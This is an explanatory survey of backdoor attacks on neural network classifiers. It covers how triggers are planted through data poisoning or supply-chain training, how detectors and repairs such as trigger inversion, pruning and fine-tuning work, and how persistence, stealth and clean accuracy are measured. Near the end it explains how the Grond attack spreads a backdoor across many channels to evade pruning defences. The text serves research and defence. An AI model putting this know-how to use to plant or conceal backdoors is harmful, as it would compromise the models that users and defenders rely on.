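# Trade-offs between persistence, stealth and clean accuracy in neural network backdoors

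## How backdoors are planted, detected and removed

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a pattern, phrase or slight perturbation that the attacker chose in advance. On all other inputs the model works as users expect, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. In *BadNets*, an early and much-copied example, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a traffic-sign detector that handled clean signs about as well as a model without the backdoor, but misclassified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on them.

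Attackers can plant backdoors because few organisations build a model entirely on their own. They collect data from the web, pay someone else to run the training, or adapt a model that a stranger published. An attacker at any of these points wants the backdoor to survive repair, meaning any change to a suspect model intended to remove it (persistence), and to escape detection (stealth). The attacker also wants the model to stay as accurate as a clean one on ordinary inputs (clean accuracy). These aims may conflict, so that gaining on one means losing on another. Judging whether they do requires knowing how attackers plant backdoors and what defenders can do about them.

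### One patch, worked through

The simplest attack needs only some altered training pictures. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, ran it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing. They stamped a white square, four pixels by four, into the bottom right corner of some training pictures and relabelled those pictures as one target digit, whatever digit they really showed. Then they trained a small network in the usual way. (Across their tasks the altered share of the training data, the poisoning rate, ran from 10% to 20%.)

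Training adjusts the weights to use whatever predicts the labels. In the stamped pictures, the square predicts the label perfectly and the pen strokes predict it badly, so the network learns to rely on the square over the strokes when the square is present. The strokes still predict the labels of the unstamped pictures, so the network keeps its ability to read them.

Two numbers describe the result:

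$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\text{correct answers on ordinary test pictures}}{\text{ordinary test pictures}}$$

$$\text{attack success rate (ASR)} = \frac{\text{triggered pictures classified as the target}}{\text{triggered pictures}}$$

The backdoored digit model had a clean accuracy of 98.54%, or 9,854 pictures out of 10,000. The same network trained on clean data reached 98.88%, or 34 more pictures. The backdoored model's ASR was 99.90%. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) leaves pictures that already belong to the target class out of the ASR, because a clean model puts those pictures in the target class anyway, which would give it an ASR of about 10% in a ten-class problem. With that exclusion, roughly 9,000 test digits remain, and an ASR of 99.90% would mean that the square failed on about nine of them.

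Gu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate in their digit experiments. With more stamped pictures in the training data, the network gave the attacker's label more often on triggered inputs but made more errors on clean ones. Even the simplest attack therefore involves a trade-off, although the loss of clean accuracy was tiny. Across their 90 single-target attacks, the error rate on clean digits never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points.

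Xu and Koffas (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, sort backdoor attacks and defences by where the backdoor leaves traces. Input space is the pictures themselves, where a person might notice a white square. Feature space is the set of values, called activations, that the network's inner layers compute from a picture. Each picture is a point in this space, and triggered pictures may cluster away from clean ones. Parameter space is the network's weights. Hiding a backdoor in one space doesn't guarantee that it is hidden in the others. Xu and Koffas point out that attacks with invisible triggers can stand out more in feature space than attacks with a visible patch, and they conjecture that a trigger that changes fewer pixels has to rely on more influential features to work.

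### Who attacks, and what the defender holds

A data-poisoning attacker can only contribute training examples, for instance by putting doctored pictures online for someone to collect. Someone else chooses the settings, runs the training and sometimes labels the data. The defender is then in a strong position, with the full training set, control of the training run and the finished weights. False labels make the attack easier to detect, because anyone who looks at a picture of a 7 labelled "4" can see the error. Some attackers therefore use "clean-label" poisoning, which alters pictures but leaves their labels correct.

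A supply-chain attacker controls the training or the weights and delivers a finished model. This attacker can poison as much data as they like, add terms to the training objective that reward concealment, or edit weights by hand. But in the scenario Gu and colleagues describe, the attacker cannot control the customer's check. The customer tests the model on private data and rejects it if accuracy falls below an agreed level, so the attack must preserve clean accuracy to succeed.

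The customer never sees the training data, so they can't use any defence that depends on it. They usually have only the weights and a small clean dataset. In Xu and Koffas's comparison, most defences received clean data amounting to 1% of the training set, and two received 5%. A customer who reaches the model only through an online service can send queries and read the answers, which may be enough to detect a backdoor, but they can't repair the model without its weights. Attackers also differ in their access, so a stealthy, persistent backdoor from a supply-chain attacker is weak evidence about what a data poisoner could achieve.

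### Finding a backdoor

**Trigger inversion** means searching for an input change that forces one particular output. In Wang and colleagues' method, Neural Cleanse, the defender takes each label $t$ in turn and looks for a mask $m$ (which pixels to overwrite, and how heavily) and a pattern $\Delta$ (what to write there). A picture $x$ becomes

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta$$

and the search minimises

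$$\ell(t, f(x')) + \lambda\,|m|$$

where $f$ is the model, $\ell$ is the classification error with respect to $t$, $|m|$ is the size of the mask, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily size counts. Pushing every picture into an ordinary class should take a large change. Pushing every picture into a backdoored class takes only something the size of the patch, so the defender looks for a label whose recovered trigger is abnormally small. The test divides each size's distance from the median by the typical distance (the median absolute deviation, suitably scaled) and flags small triggers that score above 2.

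On the digit model, the search recovered a trigger of size 12, against 16 for the real square. All six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues tested scored above 3, and all the clean ones scored below 2. The method needs the weights and some clean pictures. It also assumes a small trigger aimed at few labels. On traffic signs 32 pixels wide, patches larger than 14 by 14 pixels fell below the detection threshold. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, likewise find across the literature that reverse-engineering tools work well against reusable patches but poorly when the trigger differs between inputs.

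Defenders can **inspect the training data** only if they have access to it. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues look for poisoned examples by comparing the network's activations. Real 4s and 7s stamped with a trigger may both be labelled "4", but the network uses different features to classify them, so their activations tend to fall into separate groups. Spectral detectors also rely on this separation, using the directions in which the activations vary most.

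**Inspection of neurons and weights** relies on the observation that a patch backdoor often uses its own filters or neurons. Gu and colleagues found filters dedicated to the trigger in their digit network, and groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present in their traffic-sign network. A neuron-level detector looks for such outliers without knowing the trigger. One version needs no data. It computes from the weights how sharply each channel can react to a change in its input and flags the most reactive ones.

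**Classifiers trained on many models** detect backdoors with a learned rule instead of a hand-made one. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a large set of small models, some clean and some with backdoors of many kinds. They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from their outputs on ten queries, which were tuned along with the classifier. The average AUC was 97%. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. Against an attacker who knew the detection system, the AUC was about 90% after the researchers randomised part of the system. Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, also feed a fixed set of patterns to a suspect network to expose a backdoor.

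The broadest test of these ideas is TrojAI, a multi-year programme of the US intelligence community's research agency. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes classifiers that detect backdoors from statistics of the weights. One such system reached an AUC of 0.99 on some tasks but 0.75 on object detection, and performance fell as models grew. Trigger inversion takes far more computation, but the report calls it arguably the most successful approach, especially on the larger models of the later rounds. For large language models, the report calls the traditional methods obsolete because the space of possible text triggers is so large.

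### Removing a backdoor

**Fine-tuning on clean data** continues training on pictures that carry no trigger. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) explains why this can fail. If the backdoor's neurons output zero on clean pictures, they contribute nothing to the error there, so reducing that error doesn't require changing their weights. In the paper's experiments, fine-tuning cut the ASR of a face-recognition backdoor from 100% to zero, but that of a traffic-sign backdoor only from 99% to 92%.

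**Pruning** removes those silent neurons. The defender runs clean inputs through the model, ranks neurons by average activation, and deletes them, starting with the least active, until accuracy falls by more than the defender will accept. When Liu and colleagues limited the accuracy loss to about four percentage points, pruning cut the ASR from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs. Their fine-pruning method prunes first, then fine-tunes the model to recover lost accuracy.

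**Fine-tuning guided by a recovered trigger** uses trigger inversion to repair a backdoored model. Wang and colleagues stamped the recovered trigger onto a fifth of a small clean training sample, kept the correct labels, and trained the model for one pass. On the digit model, the ASR fell from 99.90% to 0.57%, while clean accuracy fell from 98.54% to 97.69%. The same amount of training without the recovered trigger left the ASR at 93.37%. Nearly all of the reduction therefore depended on the recovered trigger, so this repair fails against backdoors that defeat inversion.

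**Distillation** trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs or internal activity of another, the teacher. If the teacher is a suspect model and the student is new and trained only on clean pictures, the training doesn't include the teacher's response to the trigger, so the student may not acquire the backdoor. Defenders also use distillation to clean an existing network. *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) matches attention maps, which record the parts of a picture that a layer responds to, and reports much better removal than plain fine-tuning or pruning. *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that this method still left a non-negligible attack success rate (ASR) and lowered accuracy, and proposed also matching the relations between maps from different layers.

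How much depends on the choice of repair is easiest to see when the backdoor stays the same. Xu and Koffas put a patch backdoor into a ResNet18, a standard image network, trained on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection, and then applied a range of repairs to it. Some of their results:

| Repair | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.13 | 100 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 91.07 | 43.96 |
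| Fine-pruning | 92.42 | 71.71 |
| Pruning neurons exposed by adding noise to the weights | 91.60 | 1.06 |
| Pruning neurons exposed by unlearning and relearning the task | 84.04 | 13.82 |
| Fine-tuning with a recovered trigger | 91.26 | 13.12 |

The patch appears to survive fine-pruning but not the noise-based method, so a claim that a backdoor "survives repair" means little unless it specifies the repair method. A defender unwilling to lose nine points of accuracy must also rule out one of these methods. Even a low final ASR does not show that the backdoor is gone. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal unsolved because a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains.

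### Why surviving repair should leave a mark

Repairs disturb a model's weights. A backdoor that relies on a weak signal should vanish under a small disturbance, so an attacker who wants persistence would seem to need a stronger one, such as larger weights, sharper activations or more training on the trigger. Detectors measure these same things, which may also reduce the model's accuracy on clean inputs.

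In an early experiment by Gu and colleagues, strengthening a backdoor also reduced clean accuracy. A user received their backdoored US traffic-sign model and retrained its final layers on Swedish signs. The retrained model classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly and 61.6% of triggered ones, where lower accuracy on triggered signs is better for the attacker. To strengthen the backdoor, they multiplied the input weights of the trigger-detecting neurons by a constant before the user received the model. A factor of 10 reduced accuracy to 49.7% on triggered signs and 71.3% on clean ones, and a factor of 100 reduced it to 30.8% and 59.4%. Still, scaling up a few neurons after training is one of the crudest ways to strengthen a backdoor, so these results are poor evidence of how much clean accuracy a careful attacker would lose.

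Liu and colleagues tried something subtler, a backdoor trained to share neurons with the ordinary task so that pruning could not separate them. On speech recognition it cost almost no clean accuracy (98.8% against 99.0% for the ordinary backdoor), yet pruning it down to the same 13% ASR now cost the defender 55 points of accuracy instead of four. On traffic signs the bill came due elsewhere. Because clean pictures now activated the backdoor's neurons, fine-tuning could reach them, and it cut the ASR from 90% to 42%, where the ordinary backdoor had stayed above 90%. (On speech the shared backdoor held up slightly better than the ordinary one under fine-tuning, so this wasn't a general rule even within one paper.)

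Reese and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a stronger backdoor in a large model must be more conspicuous in some particular place, as the intuition also assumes. A strong backdoor in a small network requires big changes to a few weights, but in a network with spare capacity, an equally strong one can consist of many changes, each too slight to stand out from normal variation.

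## What persistence, stealth and clean accuracy measure

Persistence is measured against a particular repair method, and stealth against a particular detector. A claim that making a backdoor more persistent makes it less stealthy can therefore be true for one defender and false for another. Whether a loss of clean accuracy hurts the attacker also depends on who checks the model, how many test images they use, and what baseline they compare it with.

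### Persistence against a named repair

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, define persistence (they call it robustness) through a game. An attacker slips poisoned images into a training set. The defender may filter the set, trains a model on it, and then repairs the model with a small number of trusted images. The game ends with two numbers, the repaired model's clean accuracy and its ASR. Since a defender can always destroy a backdoor by resetting the weights, which destroys the model too, the final ASR means little without a limit on lost accuracy. In symbols, the persistence of a backdoored model $\theta$ against a repair $R$ is

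$$P_R(r,\Delta)=\min\{\text{ASR}(\theta') : \theta'\in R(\theta,r),\ \text{acc}(\theta)-\text{acc}(\theta')\le\Delta\}$$

where $R(\theta,r)$ is the set of models that the repair can reach with $r$ clean examples, $\text{acc}$ is clean accuracy, and $\Delta$ is the accuracy budget, the loss that the defender will accept.

Lukas and Kerschbaum set $\Delta$ at two percentage points, so a model with 95% clean accuracy may fall to 93%, and they count a model as repaired once its ASR is 5% or less. They knew of no earlier defence paper that stated its budget. Later work doesn't always use the same budget. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) lets pruning continue until clean accuracy has dropped by 5%. A backdoor could easily survive pruning under the tighter limit but not the looser one.

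The minimum in the formula somewhat overstates what the defender can do, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure how far the ASR falls. Lukas and Kerschbaum address this by having the defender plant a known patch backdoor in a model of their own and tune each repair on that model.

Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, studied a backdoor that can make a model assign an image to any of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. When they fine-tuned the model, the attack success rate fell roughly linearly with the clean accuracy they were willing to lose. This doesn't hold for every repair. Fine-tuning on a recovered trigger reduces clean accuracy only slightly, so allowing a larger loss hardly helps.

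The amount of clean data mattered at least as much. With 1% of the training set (about 12,800 images) and a two-point budget, fine-tuning only reduced the ASR from 80.1% to 70.3%. Removing the same backdoor completely within that budget took about 40% of the training set (512,466 images) and somewhat more aggressive settings. This backdoor's persistence is therefore either 70% or zero, depending on how many images the defender can vet, and few defenders could vet half a million.

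Papers use "robust" for two different properties, which Guo and colleagues separate. Backdoor robustness, or persistence, is survival of fine-tuning, retraining or pruning. Trigger robustness is whether the trigger still works after a camera has distorted it through distance, angle or lighting. Persistence can be tested only by changing the model. Compressing or blurring an image changes the input and leaves the weights alone, so it tests trigger robustness. A trigger that survives heavy compression may activate a backdoor that a few passes of fine-tuning would erase. Blurring every incoming image may block a delicate trigger, but the backdoor is still there if someone later switches the blurring off.

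In federated learning, many participants train a shared model by sending in updates. An attacker may take part for a while and then leave, after which ordinary training can remove the backdoor. *STAIN-FL* (2026), which attacks a shared video classifier, counts the training rounds after the attack until the attack success rate (ASR) falls below a threshold and stays there, using thresholds from 50% down to 20%. It also counts the rounds until the ASR stops fluctuating, but this doesn't show whether the backdoor survives, since the ASR can settle at zero.

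### Removed, dormant or never planted

To see whether a low ASR after repair means that the backdoor is gone, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, compared how the neurons tied to the trigger respond in a repaired model and in the original backdoored one. They scaled the similarity so that a clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1. Many repaired models scored high although their ASR was near zero, and a slightly altered trigger often got the attacker's label again. (An attacker can also build in dormancy from the start, as in *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024), where the delivered model does not react even to its own trigger.)

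However, small optimised changes to an image fool clean classifiers too. Zhu and colleagues ran the same search on clean models, and it succeeded 61.72% of the time on average, against 79.31% on repaired models. Leftover backdoor activity therefore explains about 18 points of the success, and the ordinary vulnerability of image classifiers to such changes explains the rest. The gap varied a lot. For a ResNet18, the clean and repaired rates were 85.00% and 93.92% on CIFAR-10, but 39.76% and 71.04% on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller pictures.

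The same problem affects plain ASR. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) examines text attacks in which the attacker activates the backdoor by rewriting a sentence in a particular style, such as poetry. On a hate-speech dataset, poetry produced the attacker's label 90.04% of the time in a backdoored classifier and 88.55% of the time in one trained only on clean data. Some rewritten sentences were unlike anything in the training data, and others had changed meaning so much that the attacker's label was now correct. By contrast, triggers made of fixed inserted words had an ASR of 8% to 9% on clean models and 100% on backdoored ones.

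Shen and colleagues therefore propose reporting the difference:

$$\text{ASRD}=\left|\text{ASR}(f_p,T)-\text{ASR}(f_c,T)\right|$$

where $f_p$ is the model trained on poisoned data, $f_c$ the same kind of model trained on clean data, and $T$ the same set of triggered inputs. The poetry trigger scores 1.49 points.

This baseline matters even more for persistence than for the original attack. If a defender repaired the poetry model perfectly, making it identical to a clean one, its ASR would still be 88.55%, and anyone who looked only at the ASR would conclude that the backdoor had kept 98% of its strength. An attack that barely raises ASR above the clean model's can therefore seem impossible to remove. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* avoids this mistake by measuring ASR and clean accuracy on both the backdoored model and a matching clean one, with the same triggered samples. Lukas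 and Kerschbaum subtract the share of triggered images whose true label is already the target, a weaker correction because it does not account for a clean model's errors.

### Stealth against a named detector

For stealth, Lukas and Kerschbaum use a second game. Someone trains one model on clean data and one on poisoned data, tosses a fair coin, and hands one of the two to a detector along with some trusted images. If TPR is the share of backdoored models that the detector flags and FPR the share of clean models that it flags, then

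$$\Pr(\text{correct})=\tfrac12\,\text{TPR}+\tfrac12(1-\text{FPR})=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$$

The size of the difference, $|\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}|$, is the detector's distinguishing advantage. A detector that flags 80% of backdoored models and 30% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.5 and is right 75% of the time. Flagging everything gives an advantage of zero, however impressive the TPR looks alone. (Formal undetectability requires a negligible advantage for every efficient algorithm, which is far more than the failure of one detector.)

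Many papers measure the traces a backdoor leaves rather than test whether a detector finds it. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measured such traces for ten attacks on four image datasets. BppAttack, which slightly coarsens the colours, left the smallest traces in the images. Adap-Patch left the smallest in feature space, and Grond left the smallest in the weights. Input and weight measures had a mildly negative rank correlation (−0.28 within datasets), so less visible triggers tended to leave somewhat larger traces in the weights. Many of these measurements require the trigger, which a defender does not have, so they show that a trace exists but not whether anyone would find it.

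A failed backdoor also leaves few traces. When Tajalli and colleagues poisoned 5% of Tiny ImageNet with BppAttack, the distance between triggered and ordinary images in feature space was 1.36. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, the distance was only 0.049, but the backdoor rarely worked, with an ASR of 4.72%. When they repeated their rankings without the weak backdoors, the same three attacks still ranked highest. However, with a minimum ASR of 80%, the feature and weight results each depend on a single remaining configuration.

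An attacker may want a low ASR because it can help a backdoor evade detection. In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, Riaz and Yu (2026) planted ordinary backdoors and then weakened the link between trigger and target. Four detectors, including Neural Cleanse, caught the strong versions and missed the weak ones. One detector counts any anomaly score above 1 as a backdoor, and its score fell from 2.511 to 0.219. The attacker keeps a copy of the model and searches it for a triggered input that works, so one success in many tries may be enough. Optimisation also pushed triggered inputs to the target in fewer steps on the weakened models than on clean ones, which suggests that part of the backdoor remained.

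A low measured ASR is therefore poor evidence that a model is clean. Attackers can also make a backdoor stealthier by making it less reliable, and readers can't see this trade-off if a paper reports that a detector failed without giving the ASR at which it failed.

### An accuracy check is a detector

A customer who rejects any model below an agreed accuracy is running a detector. The test compares one statistic with a threshold, so it has a TPR and an FPR. Several papers likewise treat clean accuracy as a matter of stealth. Guo and colleagues call unchanged accuracy "stealthiness at test time", and *BITE* (2022), which presents an attack on text classifiers, uses clean accuracy to measure stealth at the level of the model. Abbasi and colleagues list the change in clean performance under a trade-off between utility and stealth.

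Clean accuracy is partly a measure of stealth, because low accuracy can make a defender suspicious. The trade-off between stealth and clean accuracy is therefore partly a conflict between passing an accuracy check and evading other detectors. Lukas and Kerschbaum point out that an attacker also wants an accurate model because the defender is more likely to deploy it. A buyer can reject a mediocre model without suspecting a backdoor.

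How good a detector is it? For a model with true accuracy $p$ and a test on $n$ randomly drawn images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose a clean model would reach 95% accuracy and the backdoor lowers this by one point, to 94%. On 10,000 test images the standard error is $\sqrt{0.94\times0.06/10{,}000}$, or about 0.24 points, so the drop is more than four standard errors and is easy to detect. On 500 images the standard error is 1.06 points, so the drop is too small to detect reliably. A one-point drop equals two standard errors at about 2,260 images.

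Testing both models on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because only images that one model classifies correctly and the other doesn't affect the difference in accuracy. If the clean model alone is right on 2% of images and the backdoored model alone on 1%, the standard error of the difference is about 0.17 percentage points on 10,000 images and 0.77 on 500. The difference itself is 1 point, so 500 images are still too few to distinguish it reliably from sampling noise.

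All of this assumes that the buyer knows what a clean model would have scored, but someone who pays another company to train a model usually has no clean model to compare it with. In Tajalli and colleagues' tests, WaNet, an attack that warps images slightly, lowered accuracy from 73.3% to 66.8% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. That loss is obvious next to the clean model's score. Without that score, 66.8% might look acceptable for a problem with 100 classes, and a buyer who had asked for 65% would accept the model.

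A single clean model is an imperfect baseline. Schneider and colleagues trained a clean ImageNet classifier that reached 68.49% accuracy. All twelve of their backdoored models, including those with a simpler comparison attack, scored higher, between 68.51% and 69.78%. The differences presumably come from ordinary variation between training runs, not from the backdoors. Testing on more images wouldn't remove that variation, so the defender would need several clean models to know what range is normal.

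Some defenders do have a baseline, though. A buyer can look up published results for the same architecture and dataset. An organisation that trains its own models can compare against earlier runs, and the operator of a federated system can compare against previous rounds. *STAIN-FL* uses the federated baseline and calls an attack stealthy if accuracy falls by less than 5% from the average of the five rounds before the attack. The paper sets this limit because accuracy normally fluctuates by two or three percent. The limit is lenient to the attacker, since a four-percent drop would count as stealthy even though it exceeds the normal fluctuation.

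The objection weakens the accuracy check but doesn't make it useless. Without a good baseline, the check catches only large losses in accuracy. The supply-chain attacker has the most control over the model and probably also faces the customers least able to notice a small loss.

### Three strengths of claim

People who say that persistence, stealth and clean accuracy conflict may mean that meeting all three is logically impossible, that the three conflict in the attacks built so far, or that an attacker can meet all three but needs more access or effort to do it. These claims require very different evidence.

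A claim that persistence, stealth and clean accuracy are logically incompatible needs a proof, and a single attack that achieves all three refutes it. The claim must also specify what the defender can do. The three goals are clearly compatible if the defender only fine-tunes briefly and checks one statistic. A defender with enough clean data can train a replacement from random weights, in which case no backdoor in the old model's weights persists and the claim is trivially true.

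Lukas and Kerschbaum call the trade-off between persistence and stealth "fundamental", but their evidence concerns known attacks. They tested six published data-poisoning attacks and one of their own against a repair method and a detector that they had also designed, and none was both persistent and undetectable. When the attacker controlled training, an attack kept an ASR of at least 75% after repair while the detector's AUC stayed at or below 0.66. That AUC is still better than guessing, so the attack was detectable, but the result suggests that a good part of the trade-off depends on the attacker's access to training.

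### Comparing attacks on several goals

Take three invented attacks, all measured against the same repair and the same detector:

| Attack | ASR after repair | Detector's AUC | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.95 | 0.1 points |
| B | 40% | 0.60 | 1.5 points |
| C | 35% | 0.80 | 0.1 points |

If only persistence and stealth count, B beats C on both, so an attacker has no reason to use C. Neither A nor B beats the other, because A survives repair better and B is harder to detect. A and B form the Pareto front, the set of attacks that no rival beats on one goal without losing on another. If clean accuracy also counts, C joins the front because it loses far less accuracy than B. An attack can therefore look pointless when the comparison leaves out a goal on which it does better.

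A front built from known attacks shows what people have achieved so far. If a new attack combined A's persistence with B's AUC, the apparent trade-off between those two goals would vanish. The front also depends on what attackers can do, so Lukas and Kerschbaum draw separate fronts for attackers who poison data and attackers who control training.

Real comparisons involve several repairs, and it's tempting to average over them. Lukas and Kerschbaum's results show why this goes wrong. One attack, which uses an optimised perturbation as its trigger and leaves labels correct, had these ASRs on CIFAR-10 after repairs with 1% clean data and a two-point budget (each from a single run):

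| Repair | Remaining ASR |
|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 95% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 95% |
| Fine-tuning with a recovered trigger | 95% |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on large weights | 64% |
| Lukas and Kerschbaum's own repair | 1% |

The average is 70%, but the last repair removes the backdoor. The attacker has to commit to a backdoor before the defender chooses a repair, so a claim of general persistence should be tested against the lowest figure. The average can still give some indication of an attacker's prospects, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which repair has worked, and trying several uses up the accuracy the defender is willing to lose.

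For stealth, the equivalent is the detector that does best. A defender who runs ten detectors catches a backdoored model if one of them flags it, even if the other nine miss it. But running all ten also produces more false positives. If each detector wrongly flags 5% of clean models, independently of the others, together they flag about 40% of them.

Averaging over attacks misleads in the same way when evaluating a repair. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, Neural Cleanse left an average ASR of 57.18% across seven attacks. ASR fell below 3% for three of the backdoors but stayed above 97% for the other four, where it had been before the repair.

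## Spreading a backdoor across many neurons

Persistence and stealth can go together against defences that examine individual neurons, although strengthening a backdoor ought to help it survive repair and make it easier to find. Pruning deletes the neurons that stand out, so a backdoor that depends on conspicuous neurons is easy to find and remove. Spreading the backdoor over many unremarkable neurons should make both harder. Xu and Koffas, with Zhuoran Liu and Stjepan Picek, used this idea to build an attack called Grond, which they tested against 17 defences.

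### Why training puts a backdoor in a few neurons

Each layer of an image network contains channels, which are filters that respond to some pattern in the picture. (Papers on backdoors often call them neurons.) Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, measure a channel's part in a backdoor by its trigger-activated change, or TAC. They run the same pictures through the network with and without the trigger and average the difference in the channel's output:

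$$\text{TAC}_k=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\lVert F_k(x)-F_k(G(x))\rVert$$

where $D$ is a set of clean pictures, $F_k(x)$ is the output of channel $k$ for picture $x$, and $G(x)$ is the same picture with the trigger. In a ResNet18 with a patch backdoor, some layers had a few channels with a TAC far above the rest.

A small trigger can produce a high TAC only in a sensitive channel. A channel's Lipschitz constant $L_k$ is the most that its output can change per unit of change in the picture, so $\lVert F_k(x)-F_k(x')\rVert\le L_k\lVert x-x'\rVert$ for any two pictures. If the second picture is the first with the trigger added, averaging over $D$ gives

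$$\text{TAC}_k\le L_k\times\text{average size of the change the trigger makes}$$

So the fainter the trigger, the more sensitive a channel must be to respond strongly to it.

An attacker can spread a trigger's effect across many channels so that no single channel has to respond strongly. Suppose the trigger has to add 10 to the target class's score, and each channel feeds into that score with a weight of 0.5. A single channel would have to change by 20, but with a hundred channels, each would have to change by only 0.2, which could pass for ordinary variation.

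Ordinary training nevertheless tends to concentrate a backdoor in a few neurons. The training objective doesn't reward spreading it. Training also adjusts each connection in proportion to the activity passing through it, so the channels that already respond a little to the trigger probably grow fastest. Xu and Koffas tested ten earlier attacks by deleting the neurons with the highest TAC from the backdoored networks. For every attack, they found a TAC threshold that removed the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high.

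### Finding those neurons without the trigger

A defender can't calculate TAC, because that requires the trigger. Zheng and colleagues instead estimate sensitivity from the weights, using an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant:

$$L_k\le\lVert w_k\rVert\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma(W_i)$$

Here $w_k$ is the channel's own weights, $l$ is its layer, and $\sigma(W_i)$ is the largest factor by which the earlier layer $i$ can stretch its input. All channels in a layer share the product, so the defender can rank them by their own weights alone. In the patch-backdoored ResNet18, most channels with extreme TACs also had abnormally high bounds.

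Channel Lipschitz pruning uses this to repair a model. For each layer, the defender computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of the channels' scores and deletes every channel scoring above $\mu+us$, for a chosen $u$. If the scores in a clean layer with 512 channels followed a bell curve, $u=3$ would delete fewer than one channel on average, so pruning should do little damage to a clean model.

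In adversarial neuron pruning, introduced in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021), the defender searches for small weight changes that activate the backdoor, then prunes the neurons this exposes. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains why such a search works even with clean images. It multiplies each neuron's weights by $1+\delta$, with $\delta$ small, and looks for the values of $\delta$ that cause the most errors. Changing the weights of ordinary neurons spreads the errors over all classes, whereas changing those of backdoor neurons tends to push clean images into the target class, because these neurons already form a shortcut to it. *BAN* uses this difference to detect backdoored models, so the same kind of weight change can serve for detection or repair.

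### How the earlier attacks fared

Xu and Koffas collected 12 earlier attacks. Their 17 defences were four pruning methods, five kinds of fine-tuning, five detectors that examine a model, two that examine individual inputs, and one that searches the training data. They counted an attack as having failed against a repair if its ASR fell below 60%. On CIFAR-10, every one of the 12 failed against at least one repair that works on the model's weights. Ten of them, all with an initial ASR of at least 90%, had these results on a ResNet18:

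| Attack | Trigger | Mean ASR after pruning (%) | Mean ASR after fine-tuning (%) | Lowest ASR after any repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | 33.90 | 34.10 | 1.06 |
| Blend | Pattern mixed into the whole picture | 39.71 | 62.04 | 0.33 |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 2.59 | 1.55 | 0.04 |
| IAD | Pattern that differs between pictures | 0.77 | 4.46 | 0.00 |
| BppAttack | Slightly coarser colours | 7.39 | 8.08 | 1.00 |
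| AdvDoor | Faint optimised perturbation | 44.56 | 57.38 | 1.23 |
| LC | Patch, with labels left correct | 37.99 | 22.60 | 0.38 |
| Narcissus | Optimised perturbation, with labels left correct | 84.53 | 64.19 | 23.98 |
| SSDT | Varies by picture, works on some classes only | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| Adap-Blend | Blended pattern, shown only in part during training | 66.10 | 33.34 | 1.19 |

The other two, DFST and DFBA, were supply-chain attacks. DFST makes the model less likely to learn simple trigger features, and DFBA edits one neuron in each layer except the last. Repairs cut the attack success rate of both to less than 10% while lowering clean accuracy by less than three points.

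FT-SAM, a kind of fine-tuning that shrinks unusually large neuron weights, alone defeated all ten attacks in the table, leaving none with an ASR above 24%. WaNet and BppAttack, which have nearly invisible triggers, did much worse on average than the plain patch. This fits the inequality above, since a fainter trigger needs more sensitive channels.

The finding depends slightly on how much accuracy the defender is willing to lose. With Lukas and Kerschbaum's limit of two percentage points, nine of the ten attacks still fail. LC survives because every repair that Xu and Koffas ran on it lowered accuracy by more than two points (FT-SAM, for instance, lowered it by 2.85). However, they used each repair's default settings, and milder settings might have worked within the limit.

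### How Grond spreads the backdoor

Grond is a supply-chain attack, so the attacker controls the training and can apply the defender's test in advance. After each pass through the training data, the attacker scores the channels with a version of Zheng and colleagues' bound and pulls any outliers back towards the rest of their layer. This stops the backdoor from continuing to grow in the channels where it started, so further training has to fit the poisoned pictures through others. After many rounds, the backdoor depends on small contributions from many channels. Xu and Koffas compare training a backdoor against a defence in this way to adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks so that it will resist them.

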